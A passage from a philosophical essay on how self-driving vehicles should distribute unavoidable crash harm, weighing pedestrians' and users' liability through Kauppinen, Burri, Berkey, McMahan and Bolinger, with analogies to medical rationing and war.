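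The reply is reasonable, but it leaves the argument with less support. In ordinary self-defence, a critic who rejects luck egalitarianism can still say that the driver is about to kill the pedestrian and has no right to do so. Ana is not about to kill anyone, so the argument in her case rests entirely on the idea that people should bear the consequences of their choices, or on something like Scanlon's version of it.

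Moreover, Ana endangers Ben only if vehicles will swerve. Reviewing a 2025 book on moral dilemmas and self-driving cars in *Enter Technico*, Jan Hölzer (2025) argues that vehicles should brake by default, not take evasive action, when a crash is imminent. One of his reasons is that current systems cannot reliably detect personal characteristics or always count the people present. He also points out that philosophers have never agreed on why redirecting a trolley should be permissible, and that Thomson herself eventually gave up the view that it is. If every vehicle braked in its own lane, Ana would endanger herself and perhaps the vehicle's occupants, but not Ben, so protecting him would not require judging her responsibility.

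The theory of liability therefore matters less in the standard case than it first appears, but it still matters where braking and liability give different answers. A vehicle that only brakes will hit the marathon runners, and it will hit the man the pushers shoved into the road.

### A small lapse and a large harm

Suppose Ana glanced at the signal, misjudged it and stepped out half a second too soon. Losing her right not to be killed seems far out of proportion to that mistake. Kauppinen's conditions are deliberately easy to meet, and anyone who meets them is liable to at least some degree.

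He answers that degrees matter, and that a slightly liable person should ideally bear only a slightly larger share. But Required Risk-Shifting does not specify how much larger, and that can decide the case. If harm to Ana has a weight w between 0 and 1, and harm to Ben counts in full, the total weighted harm is 0.30w + 0.02 for going straight and 0.02w + 0.20 for swerving. The two are equal when w is about 0.64. If Ana is so reckless that harm to her counts for only half, the vehicle should go straight, because the weighted harm is 0.17 rather than 0.21. If her lapse was trivial and harm to her counts for nine tenths, the vehicle should swerve, because the weighted harm is about 0.22 rather than 0.29.

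Kauppinen proposes no such weight. His principle overrides minimising harm whenever somebody is liable, apart from exceptions such as a catastrophe. Applied strictly, it would leave Ana with a large risk to spare Ben a very small one. A weight avoids that result and fits his remark that risk-shifting should reflect the degree of liability. But someone must then decide how serious it is to cross on red before applying the theory to Ana.

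Kauppinen tests whether slight responsibility can settle who should bear the harm in a case called Conscientious Driver With a Choice. Sherry, who maintains her car well and always drives carefully, is on her way to try a new place for lunch when a freak fault sends the car toward Peter, who is sunbathing in a park. She can hit him or steer into a ravine at the risk of her own life. Kauppinen holds that Sherry is slightly liable because she knew that driving carries a non-negligible risk and could easily have stayed at home, whereas the risk that Peter's sunbathing would force a choice between lives was negligible. Since the harm can't be divided between them, she should steer into the ravine, other things being equal. She might still have a personal permission, like the one Quong defends, to let the car hit Peter. A stranger controlling the car remotely would have no such permission and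 would have to steer it into the ravine.

Kauppinen adds that Sherry may not be liable to defensive harm, since she has been so careful. This is awkward, because it would mean that Peter could not justify killing Sherry on the ground that she is liable, while a stranger with a remote control would be required to put her life at risk on that same ground. Kauppinen does not explain why liability should be easier to incur in an accident than in self-defence.

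### Is it too harsh to hold people to their choices?

Critics of luck egalitarianism, including Elizabeth Anderson, have long objected that it is harsh. If people must bear the consequences of the risks they choose to take, a hospital could apparently refuse to treat a motorcyclist who chose to ride without a helmet. Most people think the hospital should treat him anyway.

Kauppinen does not discuss this complaint, but his theory allows a partial reply. The hospital can treat the motorcyclist without injuring anyone else, but a vehicle that cannot avoid both Ana and Ben can spare her only by harming him. So harshness toward Ana has to be compared with harshness toward Ben, who made no mistake.

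The reply does not fully answer a more careful version of the objection. Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, argues that a commitment to holding people responsible cannot by itself make anyone liable to defensive harm. It can help to do so only if there are independent moral reasons for attaching this particular burden to this particular choice, the people choosing know about the burden, and they choose against a background of real equality of opportunity. Since we usually think that liability to defensive harm works the same way in just and unjust societies, Burri suggests that its basis is probably culpability rather than mere responsibility.

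Ana's case fits this fairly well. There are independent reasons to require pedestrians to wait at a red signal, and everyone knows that people who ignore it may be hit. She is also somewhat at fault, so a view based on culpability might support the same verdict, at least if she was reckless and not just inattentive. Equality of opportunity is more doubtful, because someone whose neighbourhood has few crossings, with long waits at each, has worse options than someone who lives beside a well-timed signal. Sherry's case fits much less well, because she did nothing wrong, and it is hard to see an independent reason for making death a consequence of a careful trip to lunch.

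Burri also asks how to distinguish the conscientious driver from someone who unwittingly causes a disaster by switching on a light. Neither could foresee the harm if "foreseeable" means that it would come as no surprise, and both could if it means only that the harm is conceivable. Burri therefore asks whether people may engage in the activity only if they observe certain duties of care. This is true of driving, since drivers must train, slow down in bad weather and stay off the road when drunk or sleepy, but not of switching on a light. This test is more precise than Kauppinen's talk of non-negligible risk, and it gives clear answers about Ana, who broke a duty of care, and Ben, who had hardly any such duties.

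### Should a vehicle favour its own user?

Kauppinen next applies his principles to the person inside the vehicle. In his example, Jerry keeps his self-driving car well maintained and up to date, and it has never hurt anyone. Freak circumstances send it toward Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car's computer finds only two realistic paths, one into Janey and one into a ravine with Jerry on board. Either is highly likely to cause the most serious kind of injury.

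His argument that the car should take the ravine has seven steps:

1. Even a conscientious user is at least minimally responsible for choosing to do something that she knows, or should know, may put a person who is not liable at risk of serious harm, provided that her alternatives were not unreasonably costly.
2. Anyone who is responsible in this way is liable to harm to some degree.
3. So a conscientious user is liable, to a low degree, if the risk comes about.
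4. A person sunbathing in a recreational area is not liable to harm from traffic.
5. If harm must fall on either a liable person or one who is not liable, and no other moral considerations are present, a third party who can direct it must direct it toward the liable person.
6. The vehicle's programmer is, and should be, a third party to both of them.
7. So the programmer must ensure that the vehicle will by default direct the risk, or a larger share of it, toward its user.

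One attraction of this default is that the vehicle needs to know only who is inside and who is outside, and does not have to judge anybody's conduct from sensor data. The planning software for it largely exists. Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated both the balancing vehicle and one that counted only the risk to other road users, and Kauppinen's default would be a setting somewhere between the two.

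The conclusion is that Jerry should bear "a larger share" of the burden, because his liability is slight and Janey should ideally bear some of it too. Since a death cannot be divided between them, Kauppinen suggests that the car could divide the risk by choosing at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of risking Jerry's life and a 1/5 chance of risking Janey's. A computer could easily do this in an emergency, though a human driver could not.

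The lottery is an ingenious way to reflect a small difference in liability when the harm is indivisible, but the fractions are only illustrative, and Kauppinen gives no method for deriving them. If an even chance is right for two equally innocent people, a 4/5 chance of being harmed is a large increase for a man who only used a well-maintained car. The lottery may also be hard to defend afterwards. One time in five, the manufacturer would have to tell Janey's family that the car could have spared her, that she had done nothing to lose her right to be spared, and that it drove toward her because of a random number.

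If the programmer were acting for Jerry, the argument would fail, because Jerry may be entitled to favour himself. Some writers propose letting users choose their own crash settings. Kauppinen would let them choose to sacrifice themselves but not to guarantee their own survival. Even if Sherry may let her car run on toward Peter, it does not follow that she may steer toward someone to escape the ravine, and programming a vehicle in advance to hit bystanders is closer to steering. Kauppinen does not think the default is too demanding, because it requires Jerry to accept a minute chance of dying when he buys or uses the car, rather than near-certain death for a stranger.

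### Is the user responsible at all?

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2014), Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin had already argued against holding an individual user responsible for a crash. They note that a person whose self-driving car crashes did nothing different from every other user and "was simply unlucky". They object to moral luck, the idea that the outcome of an action can affect how we should judge the person who performed it.

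Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin discuss a driver who hits a child running out from behind parked cars. Thomas Nagel had claimed that if the driver was entirely without fault, he is not to blame for his bad luck, but if he was driving a little too fast, he has reason to blame himself greatly for the child's death. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object that no driver is ever entirely without fault, since everyone who uses a car knowingly accepts a risk of hitting someone. They also argue that conduct lies on a continuum from perfectly right to outrageously wrong, and that it would be absurd if luck had no moral relevance for perfect conduct but enormous relevance for conduct that was slightly worse. They conclude that users should share responsibility for the risk they all take, by paying a tax or compulsory insurance that covers the cost of every crash.

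Kauppinen replies that bad luck may remove blame without removing liability. He considers Jerry liable, not blameworthy, because somebody has to bear the risk, and that is a foreseeable result of Jerry's choice and not of Janey's. He also cites Sven Nyholm's point that the user of a self-driving car is like a manager, who shares responsibility for what subordinates do without controlling their every action.

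The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that users knowingly take a risk and may have to pay for it collectively. They discuss who should be blamed and who should pay, which a government can decide after a crash, not who should be hit. Their preferred solution can also extend to physical risk. A default against users applies to every vehicle before anyone knows whose will fail, so each user carries a slightly higher chance of injury, just as each pays a share of the insurance. On this view, the rule does not single out the unlucky Jerry, but it still makes him the one who is injured, and a shared fund cannot spread his injury among the other users.

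It is less clear that every user resembles a manager. Burri's test suggests a distinction between owners and passengers that Kauppinen does not draw. The owner of a self-driving car has duties of care, such as maintaining it and installing updates. Someone who orders a driverless taxi has almost none, much like a bus passenger. If choosing to travel by motor vehicle were enough to make someone liable, bus passengers would be liable too, which few people would accept.

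Ordinary opinion does not follow this distinction. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, asked people in China and South Korea about vehicles that had injured a pedestrian in the same way. Respondents held the occupants of driverless cars, including driverless taxis, more responsible than passengers in conventional taxis. They did so because they expected the occupants to foresee the possible consequences of using a driverless car, not because they thought the occupants had more control over the driving. This is close to Kauppinen's condition of foreseeable risk, but it may also reflect the novelty of the technology, since riding in a conventional taxi also carries a foreseeable risk to pedestrians and respondents held those passengers less responsible.

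### Risk between vehicles

Jerry and Janey differ because only one of them is using a motor vehicle. Kauppinen's argument helps much less when a self-driving car must endanger either its own occupant or the occupants of another car. They all chose to travel by motor vehicle, so if that choice makes people liable, it makes them all liable.

Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* addresses these conflicts with a principle called Fair Risk Distribution. Under this principle, vehicles should distribute the risks of the road as equally as possible among everyone who might be harmed by motor vehicles, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to, such as reducing the total harm.

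In one of Berkey's cases, a bus on a cliffside road has swerved into the path of a self-driving car to avoid an animal. If the car continues, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back and has a 90% chance of going over the cliff with 30 passengers, an expected loss of about 28 lives. If the car drives into the cliff wall instead, its single occupant has a 10% chance of dying and, if he survives, a 50% chance of serious injury. Berkey thinks the car should drive into the wall. In another case, a self-driving sport utility vehicle can avoid an accident by crossing the road to a safe shoulder, but this will probably cause a worse one, in which an oncoming truck swerves into a stationary car and kills the two people in it.

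Berkey worries that vehicles that always protect their occupants would push risk onto people in ordinary cars. Early self-driving vehicles will probably belong mostly to the wealthy, so the richest travellers would gain the most safety, partly by shifting risk onto those who could not afford to switch. He considers the reply that users of self-driving vehicles have earned some priority by choosing the option that is safer for everyone. He would accept this if self-driving vehicles cost no more than others, because people who kept driving themselves would then be imposing extra risk for their own enjoyment and should bear more of it. But a choice counts against someone only if the safer alternative was roughly as accessible to them as to other people.

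He reaches a conclusion about pedestrians like Kauppinen's. Pedestrians impose no risk on others simply by using the road, and cyclists impose relatively little, so it may be wrong for a vehicle to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several occupants. He mentions this only briefly and does not defend it in detail.

Buyers would resist both proposals. Berkey, like Hübner and White, cites surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their occupants to save more lives, but did not want to buy one. Berkey concludes that every manufacturer has a duty not to be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants. He thinks that once one company has done so, others are probably permitted to follow, because holding back would no longer change how risk is distributed. A default that put extra risk on users would be even harder to sustain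 without a law binding every manufacturer.

### Users with no other transport

In Kauppinen's argument about Jerry, the user is responsible only if the alternatives were not unreasonably burdensome. Jerry could presumably have driven himself, taken a train or stayed at home. But Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin list independent travel for disabled and elderly people among the possible benefits of self-driving cars, and some of those people will have no other way to travel.

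Imagine a blind woman who lives in a village without a bus service and goes to work in a self-driving car. It fails, as Jerry's did, and must endanger either her or Janey. She knew that cars carry a risk and chose to travel, but her alternative was to give up her job. If a driver is not liable when a heart attack patient has no other way to reach hospital, she is plausibly not liable either, although her need is less urgent. The same seems true when she goes out for lunch. Missing one lunch would matter little, but she would face the same choice on every trip, and forgoing them all would mean giving up most of her life outside the house.

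If the blind woman is not liable, Kauppinen's principles give no reason to direct the risk toward her. She and Janey both still have their rights, and when the harms are equal neither should be favoured. An even lottery would give each of them a 1/2 chance of being endangered. The default gives the blind woman a 4/5 chance because of a responsibility she does not have. Burri's requirement of equal opportunity and Berkey's point about access both support the conclusion that her choice cannot count against her as Jerry's does.

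One could argue that Janey gains nothing from the car and that no alternative to being in the park would make her any more responsible. On the claims version of Hübner and White's view, this might still give her a stronger claim than the blind woman. But that argument burdens people for using vehicles even when they could not have avoided it, so the burden no longer follows responsible choice.

A manufacturer could exempt users who have no reasonable alternative. The exemption should depend on their transport options, not on a diagnosis, because a blind person in a city with good trains may have other ways to travel, while a sighted person on a remote farm may have none. The vehicle would need this information in advance, and users would have an incentive to exaggerate their need. The manufacturer could instead lower the extra share for everybody. That would reduce the unfairness to disabled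 users, but bystanders such as Janey would bear more risk for the convenience of people who could have taken the train.

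## The difference between status and conduct

Status is what a person is or which group they belong to, such as being blind, seventy years old, a Sikh or a soldier. Conduct is what a person does, such as crossing on red or jumping over a wall into traffic. A manufacturer that exempted the blind woman because she is blind would be responding to her status, but if it exempted her because she has no other transport, it would be responding to the choices open to her.

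Religion is a status even for a convert who chose it, so the difference between status and conduct is not the same as the difference between what people can and cannot change. Status also shapes conduct, since a person who uses a wheelchair takes different routes from a person who walks.

Most theories of liability rest on conduct because they hold people responsible for their choices. McMahan (2007) argues in *Child Soldiers* that only voluntary action can make anyone liable, even under strict liability in law, which requires no fault. A manufacturer may owe compensation for an accident she could not have prevented, but she chose to make the product and could have avoided all liability by not making it. A seventy-year-old has no similar way to avoid a risk that is based on age. Thomson's account is the exception, but even it depends on what the falling man's body is about to do to someone,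 not on what group he belongs to.

### Three questions

Kauppinen's conditions for responsibility can be turned into a test for anyone whom a vehicle might hit:

1. Did the person act?
2. Could he or she reasonably have acted otherwise?
3. Did the act create this danger?

A person is liable only if all three answers are yes.

A person's movements are not always actions. Kauppinen observes that we resent a subway passenger who bumps into us because he wasn't paying attention, but not one who lost his balance. McMahan (2004) gives a more extreme case in *The Ethics of Killing in War*. A villain kidnaps a sleeping woman and implants a device in her brain that irresistibly directs her will toward killing you. Part of her mind may watch in horror as she comes after you. McMahan holds that she, like the falling man, has lost no rights.

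Whether someone could reasonably have acted otherwise depends on what she knew and what options she had. The lost marathon runners had no reason to turn back, and for the students fleeing a terrorist attack, staying put would have been worse. Both groups caused the emergency, but under the argument from fairness, people are responsible only for choices they had a real opportunity to make differently. According to Kauppinen, how bad an alternative must be before it stops being reasonable depends on how much harm the person and the potential victim each face, and possibly on the person's own part in causing the situation.

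The person's conduct must also have helped create the danger that the vehicle now has to distribute. Suppose a car is skidding toward a bus stop where a man who drove recklessly last year is waiting. He acted voluntarily and could have driven better, but his driving last year has nothing to do with the skidding car, so steering at him because of his record would be punishment.

A person can also create a danger without being near it. In a continuation of the kidnapping story, the villain is bedridden and cannot stop the woman he programmed. You can escape only in his car, which needs the battery that powers his respirator. McMahan thinks that if you must kill one of them, you should take the battery rather than shoot the woman. So a person's position at the moment of a crash is poor evidence of who created the danger.

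### Hard cases on the road

Goodall and the philosopher of technology Lin both discuss an automated car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, points out that the helmet makes little difference to the people in the car, but that the rider without one would probably die. A car that minimises harm will therefore hit the rider with the helmet. Lin objects that this penalises a responsible decision and may encourage some riders to stop wearing helmets. He also considers the reply that the car should hit the rider without a helmet, because that rider was reckless and is more deserving of harm.

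The reply fails because a person can be reckless without being responsible for the danger. The rider could have worn a helmet, but riding without one did not cause the emergency. It affects only how badly he would be hurt, so neither he nor the other rider is liable. Treating riders without helmets as liable would also penalize Sikhs who ride in turbans, whom British law exempts from wearing helmets.

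This does not solve the puzzle, because a car that goes back to minimising harm when nobody is liable will still hit the rider with the helmet. A better complaint against the rider without one is that his choice raises the expected harm of hitting him, which sends the car toward somebody else. The car can prevent that by ignoring helmets, which Goodall mentions as one possible lesson of the case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a collision would cause a harm of 0.4 to the rider with a helmet and 0.8 to the rider without. Ignoring helmets and choosing at random would cause an average harm of 0.6, which is 50% more than always hitting the rider with the helmet. But the unprotected rider would lose only a benefit that came from putting the other rider at greater risk.

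Lin raises the same problem about cars. If automated vehicles are designed to favor collisions with cars that protect their occupants well, people who bought a safe car, or who needed a large one for their family, will bear more of the risk.

Suppose a woman in a wheelchair is travelling along the edge of the road because a delivery van is blocking the kerb ramp. She acted, and her presence in the road helped create the danger. But if the next ramp is several streets away, her alternative was to abandon her journey, and she is not liable. If she knew of a clear ramp ten metres further on, she may be liable. Her disability matters here because it affects what she could have done, not because wheelchair users are less responsible than other people. The van driver may well be liable, since he could have parked elsewhere and should have known that somebody might need the ramp. If he is sitting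 in his van, his position is rather like the bedridden villain's, though he is far less culpable.

Like Kauppinen's sunbathers, a man asleep on the grass beside a road has done nothing to create the danger if a car leaves the road and heads toward him. A man asleep in the traffic lane is different, because his presence forces the choice of whom to harm. Sleeping is not voluntary, but lying down usually is, so he may be liable if he lay down on a dare and not if he collapsed from a stroke.

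Judging an intoxicated person's responsibility also requires looking at what happened earlier. McMahan compares two people who attack someone after a drug makes them lose control. Someone else secretly drugged the first, who is not responsible at all. The second took the drug himself, expecting a pleasant high, and unexpectedly hallucinated. McMahan thinks he is slightly responsible and therefore liable. Likewise, a pedestrian who staggers into the road after someone spiked his drink is not liable, while one who chose to drink heavily and then walk home along a busy road probably is. The degree of his responsibility also matters, and it may be lower if he walked because he knew he should not drive, or if severe alcohol dependence gave him less control over how much he drank.

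Religious dress that limits vision is harder to classify as status or conduct, because putting on a garment is something a person does, but it also expresses who she is. Suppose a woman whose veil limits her side vision steps out in front of a car. It is reasonable to ask her to turn her head, but not to give up a religious practice whenever she crosses a road, even though she could have avoided the danger by dressing differently. She is not liable if she turned her head and still failed to see a speeding car, but if she stepped out without looking, she is as liable as anyone else who does that. The veil should not count against her in either case, because the act that may have created the danger was stepping out. A man in a deep hood should also turn his head, but pushing the hood back would be a much smaller burden for him than removing the veil would be for her.

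### Patients who took risks with their health

Hospitals faced a similar choice during the COVID-19 pandemic. When intensive care beds ran short, treating one patient could mean refusing another, and some writers argued that unvaccinated patients should have lower priority. Despite its name, "vaccination status" records conduct, because it shows whether a person got vaccinated.

*Rationing, Responsibility, and Vaccination during COVID-19* (Park and Davies, 2023) reviews arguments about rationing care by vaccination status. Shaw holds that people who decline a vaccine are declining the best care available and so weaken their claim to treatment later. Robertson argues that an unvaccinated patient foreseeably risks taking treatment that someone else would otherwise receive. He admits that other behaviour can create the same risk. But a hospital judging a patient who caught the virus at a crowded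 wedding would have to investigate the ventilation, the patient's mask and the local infection rate, whereas vaccination status is often in the medical record.

An easily checked criterion can still pick out the wrong people. Park and Davies describe Megan, who refuses the vaccine because she fears side effects but lives alone and never leaves home, and Pauline, who is vaccinated but ignores every other precaution. Both become ill and need a ventilator. Megan may have done more than Pauline to avoid needing one, but only Megan would lose priority if priority depended on vaccination.

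The record also leaves out what alternatives people had. Robert takes drugs that suppress his immune system and could reasonably think the vaccine would not work for him. Kathy, who is 75, believed misinformation on the internet. Joe, a healthy 25-year-old, could easily have been vaccinated, but his chance of needing intensive care was so small that it may be unreasonable to expect him to have worried. People with flexible hours can accept an appointment at short notice more easily than people with demanding jobs or relatives to care for. Some members of ethnic minorities distrust health services because of past mistreatment. In July 2022, 39% of people of Black Caribbean ethnicity in the UK were unvaccinated, compared with 9% of white British people.

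*Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care* reports that one participant in a Canadian public deliberation called people who refused the vaccine reckless but wanted to exempt First Nations, Inuit and Métis people, whom the participant did not blame for distrusting the government. That exemption would use ethnicity to correct for unequal circumstances. Many ethicists and lawyers prefer to leave conduct out altogether. *Priorisierung von Geimpften?* (Hörnle, 2022) describes a common position that patients' earlier behaviour is irrelevant in intensive care, and *Needs to address clinicians’ moral distress in treating unvaccinated COVID-19 patients* cites ethicists who would not use vaccination status even to break a tie. Some unvaccinated patients may have a weaker claim to care than others, but doctors cannot identify them from a medical record, so the case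 for lowering the whole group's priority is weak.

Whether people had alternatives is a harder question for heavy drinkers who need a new liver. *Should responsibility be used as a tiebreaker in allocation* sets out the argument that it is fair to give them lower priority when donor livers are extremely scarce. On this argument, alcoholism is a disease, but people who have it are still autonomous and had several ways to control their drinking.

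*Alcohol-related liver disease and access to liver transplantation* (Mega, Franchi and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. Twin and adoption studies suggest that alcohol use disorder is about 50% heritable, and bereavement, unemployment or untreated depression often precedes it. This makes it very difficult to say how much a particular patient could reasonably have done, though it does not show that nobody can stop drinking. Luck also plays a large part, since only an estimated 10% to 20% of heavy drinkers develop cirrhosis.

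Robertson argues that drinkers differ from unvaccinated patients because drinking is not a proximate cause of the organ shortage. This is not very convincing, since a drinker whose liver fails needs an organ that someone else could use, just as an unvaccinated patient needs a bed. Park and Davies also note that hardly anyone disputes the causal link between smoking and the shortage of organs. The better objection to penalising drinkers is that nobody can measure what alternatives they had.

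For many years, transplant programmes required these patients to abstain for six months before joining the waiting list, which excluded people too ill to survive that long. Mega and colleagues cite a 2011 study of carefully selected patients with severe alcohol-related hepatitis, in which 77% of those who had early transplants were alive after six months, compared with 23% of similar patients who did not. Many programmes have since dropped the fixed rule. They still assess the risk that a patient will return to heavy drinking, but this can be a prediction of whether the transplant will succeed rather than a judgement of blame. Moral judgements persist mainly in decisions about whom to refer and list, where they particularly disadvantage women, minorities and poorer patients.

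### Membership in war

The laws of war openly allocate harm by status. Soldiers may generally attack enemy combatants because they are combatants. Gaggioli (2018) describes how this extends to conflicts that are not between states, where forces may generally target a member of an organised armed group without proving that he is directly taking part in the fighting.

McMahan sees the legal rule as mainly practical, because wars will happen and a neutral rule that both sides can follow helps to limit the killing. But he rejects the traditional moral theory that goes with it, on which combatants become legitimate targets by posing a threat. By that standard, a murderer's victim would lose her rights by shooting back. The theory also fails to explain why soldiers may launch a surprise attack on a peaceful country's troops, who have not mobilised and threaten nobody. McMahan concludes that the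 responsibility account holds in war too, and extends it to people responsible for any other wrong that gives the opposing side a just cause.

This changes less in practice than one might expect, because he thinks that virtually all soldiers fighting for an unjust cause are responsible enough to be liable. Bazargan (2013), in *Complicitous Liability in War*, points out that many of them contribute very little to the war, so it is hard to explain why all of them may be killed if liability depends on what each person has done. Basing liability on membership explains this more simply, but only by ignoring what each individual did.

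Conduct can also serve merely as evidence of status. According to a post on Just Security, a website about national security law, the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war lets forces infer that someone belongs to an armed group from behaviour such as travelling along particular clandestine routes. The traveller then becomes a target because of his presumed membership. The post warns that people with only weak links to the group's military operations could be attacked as a result. Vehicle software would do the same if it used a person's walk or clothing to classify him as a type of pedestrian, and then scored him by that type.

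### Children and people with reduced capacity

Suppose a seven-year-old steps out on red exactly where Ana did. She moves in the same way and creates the same danger, but she does not properly understand what cars can do or what the signal is for. An adult with advanced dementia may not understand these things either. Both are less liable than Ana, if they are liable at all.

McMahan discusses this problem in the case of child soldiers. He imagines armed men who force an eight-year-old boy to kill his best friend, then abduct and indoctrinate the boy, and a few years later drug him and send him to fight. The boy may not be responsible at all. But McMahan doubts this is true of all child soldiers, because a 17-year-old is barely less capable of moral judgement than a 19-year-old. He thinks most child soldiers have diminished responsibility, and that their opponents should generally accept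 greater risks to avoid harming them.

An accurate responsibility rule must treat the seven-year-old differently from Ana, because they differ in age and what comes with it. Yet rules against discrimination often forbid using age. Lin cites the ethical code of the IEEE, an engineers' association, which commits members not to discriminate by age or disability. Germany's law on autonomous driving forbids a vehicle facing an unavoidable choice between human lives to weigh personal characteristics, although Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, note that the law does not specify whether obeying traffic rules is such a characteristic. A designer who follows these rules and still scores responsibility must judge the child as if she were an adult.

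Software could protect people by using age and disability only to lower their responsibility scores, never to raise them. This is attractive, but when harm is unavoidable, protecting one person exposes another. In the example of Ana and Ben, a vehicle that gives half weight to harm to a reckless adult will go straight. If it counts harm to a child in full, it will swerve, and Ben's expected harm will rise from 0.02 to 0.20 because the person in the road is seven instead of thirty.

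Ben has no special complaint about this, since he would face the same risk if the person in the road were a lost marathon runner. An adult who stepped out beside the child has a stronger complaint, because the vehicle would steer toward her and away from someone who did the same thing. But age matters here only as evidence of what each of them understood. Lin imagines a very different case, in which a car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother. He mentions, as a possible reason to spare the girl, that she is more of a moral innocent than almost any adult. But neither of them created the danger, so the girl's innocence gives the car no reason to prefer hitting the grandmother.

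The exemption is harder to justify for older children. A twelve-year-old who knows what a red signal means probably meets Kauppinen's conditions, if only to a small degree. McMahan accepts that his view about indivisible harms implies that a third party should side with a blameless adult soldier against a slightly responsible child. He calls this "a harsh doctrine" and suggests that soldiers may still have reason to show mercy to children who have hardly had a chance at life. But soldiers who show mercy take the extra risk themselves, whereas a vehicle that spared the child would put that risk on Ben, and would do so because of her age rather than what she understood. A better defence of a generous age limit is that software cannot tell which twelve-year-olds are mature.

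Exemptions for disability need even more care. Dementia can affect whether a person understands the danger, but deafness and paralysis affect only what she can notice or do. Software that treated every disabled person as not responsible would be wrong about most of them, and many would find it insulting. It would also miss people with invisible disabilities.

The alternative is to ignore responsibility for everyone. The vehicle then need not distinguish the child from Ana, but it also cannot protect Ben, or Sven in Kauppinen's example, on the ground that other people created the danger. This is a serious loss, but it is better than scoring everyone by adult standards. People in the road are given more risk on the ground that they are responsible for the danger, and this justification does not apply to a seven-year-old. If the law forbids software to consider age and capacity, designers should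 therefore give up responsibility scores rather than apply them without exemptions.

### Frailty and the harm-minimising rule

Predictions of harm also depend on personal characteristics, so giving up responsibility scores does not make the choice neutral. Frailty rises with age, and Goodall cites research in which drunk vehicle occupants were twice as likely to die in a crash as sober ones. If the same is true of pedestrians, a vehicle that minimises harm will tend to steer away from a drunk pedestrian, while one that allocates harm by responsibility will tend to steer toward them.

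Suppose a vehicle must hit either an older woman or a younger man. Neither is liable, and the collision would cause a harm of 0.8 to her or 0.4 to him. The table compares three ways to choose.

| Rule | Chance of hitting her | Her expected harm | His expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise total harm, using age | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ignore age and choose at random | 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
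| Equalise expected harm, using age | 1/3 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

These are the same harms as in the motorcycle example, but the reason for ignoring helmets does not apply, because the older woman did not choose to be easier to injure, as the rider did. If the vehicle ignores age, it gives her and the man an equal chance of being hit, as Geisslinger and colleagues' harm model would in a case like this, but her expected harm is then twice his. To equalise their expected harm or minimise the total, the vehicle must estimate her age. Minimising the total also puts the whole risk on the man because he is young.

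## Which behaviour may be treated as a sign of liability

Whether Ana is liable depends on what she knew and what else she could have done, and a camera records neither. Anyone who allocates harm by responsibility therefore has to treat some observable behaviour as a sign of liability, and will sometimes be wrong. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen, who published her work on this problem under the name Bolinger, asks when such a mistake wrongs the person harmed by it. She writes about self-defence, where someone may have only seconds to decide whether a stranger is about to attack.

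### Four mistakes

In each of Bolinger's cases, a woman uses a taser on a man who was never going to hurt her. In Stalker, Alex follows Dahlia in the shadows as she walks home alone at night. He stops when she stops, keeps following when she speeds up, and rushes at her when she turns into an alley. He only wants to scare her. In Testimony, an extraordinarily reliable source has wrongly told Dignitary that Alishan is a skilled assassin who intends to kill her. If the source were right, she could survive only by acting first, so she tases him when he comes up to shake hands.

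Most people think that Dignitary wronged Alishan, even though she is not to blame, and that Dahlia did not wrong Alex. Standard theories of liability do not easily explain the difference. Neither man posed a threat, so force was unnecessary in both cases, and people are normally liable only to necessary force. Quong and McMahan each add a clause for people who are responsible for seeming dangerous, but they say little about why causing a false belief should make someone liable to such serious harm.

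Dahlia's evidence came from what Alex chose to do, and he could easily have done something else. Alishan did nothing to create Dignitary's suspicion and had no way to avoid it. This difference, rather than the strength of the evidence, explains why Dignitary wrongs Alishan but Dahlia does not wrong Alex. Suppose, with invented figures, that Dignitary's source is right 99 times in 100, while only half of the men who behave like Alex go on to attack. Dignitary then has much better evidence than Dahlia, but she still wrongs Alishan.

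The other two cases are closer to real life. In Parking Garage, Aston follows Dodge through a garage at night and walks faster when she stops to find her keys. She tases him, but he is only walking to his own car, just past hers. In ATM, Dollars is withdrawing cash in a motel lobby at night. She knows that muggings in this neighbourhood mostly happen at cash machines and that Black men are the most likely muggers. Avon, who is Black, hurries across the street and in out of the rain, then reaches into his coat. Dollars thinks he is pulling out a gun and tases him, but he is reaching for his wallet.

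Bolinger considers Dodge's mistake about Aston reasonable. Aston may have been thinking only about his car, but we can expect a man to know that following a lone woman through a garage is frightening, and he could have waited or taken another route. Dollars's mistake about Avon is at best rational, and it wrongs him. Avon could have avoided alarming her only by staying away from cash machines in the area, because people have to reach for a wallet to use one.

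### Why people need a shared rule

Defenders can mistakenly harm someone harmless or fail to stop a real attacker. If everyone decides alone how to balance these errors, the people who care least about harming the innocent will be the quickest to use force, and so the safest from attack. Careful people will be in more danger, which gives everyone a reason to be less careful. Quick defenders also suspect some groups more than others, so people in those groups are wrongly harmed more often.

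Bolinger argues that people who bear this extra risk have a claim on the rest of the community, which creates the risk, and on the state, which should secure their rights. No one can fix the problem alone, so everyone has a duty to cooperate in following a norm that distributes the risk more fairly.

A norm that permitted force whenever the evidence made an attack likely would not do this. If "the evidence" means what a perfect reasoner would conclude, frightened people cannot tell whether they meet the standard, and Alishan is still exposed to force because of something he cannot control. If it means whatever the defender happens to know, the norm protects people who notice evidence selectively. Dollars is nervous, so she may notice the hand in the coat and overlook the rain. Even if all her beliefs about local crime are true, acting on them puts the risk of her mistakes on Black men.

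### The assumptive signals norm

Bolinger proposes that a community should mark certain behaviours as signals of aggression, such as aiming a weapon at someone. A defender who observes one may assume that the person is liable to defensive force, provided that several conditions hold:

1. Better evidence is not cheaply available. The defender must make a reasonable effort to find out more, because it is unfair to make someone else bear a serious risk to save her a little trouble.
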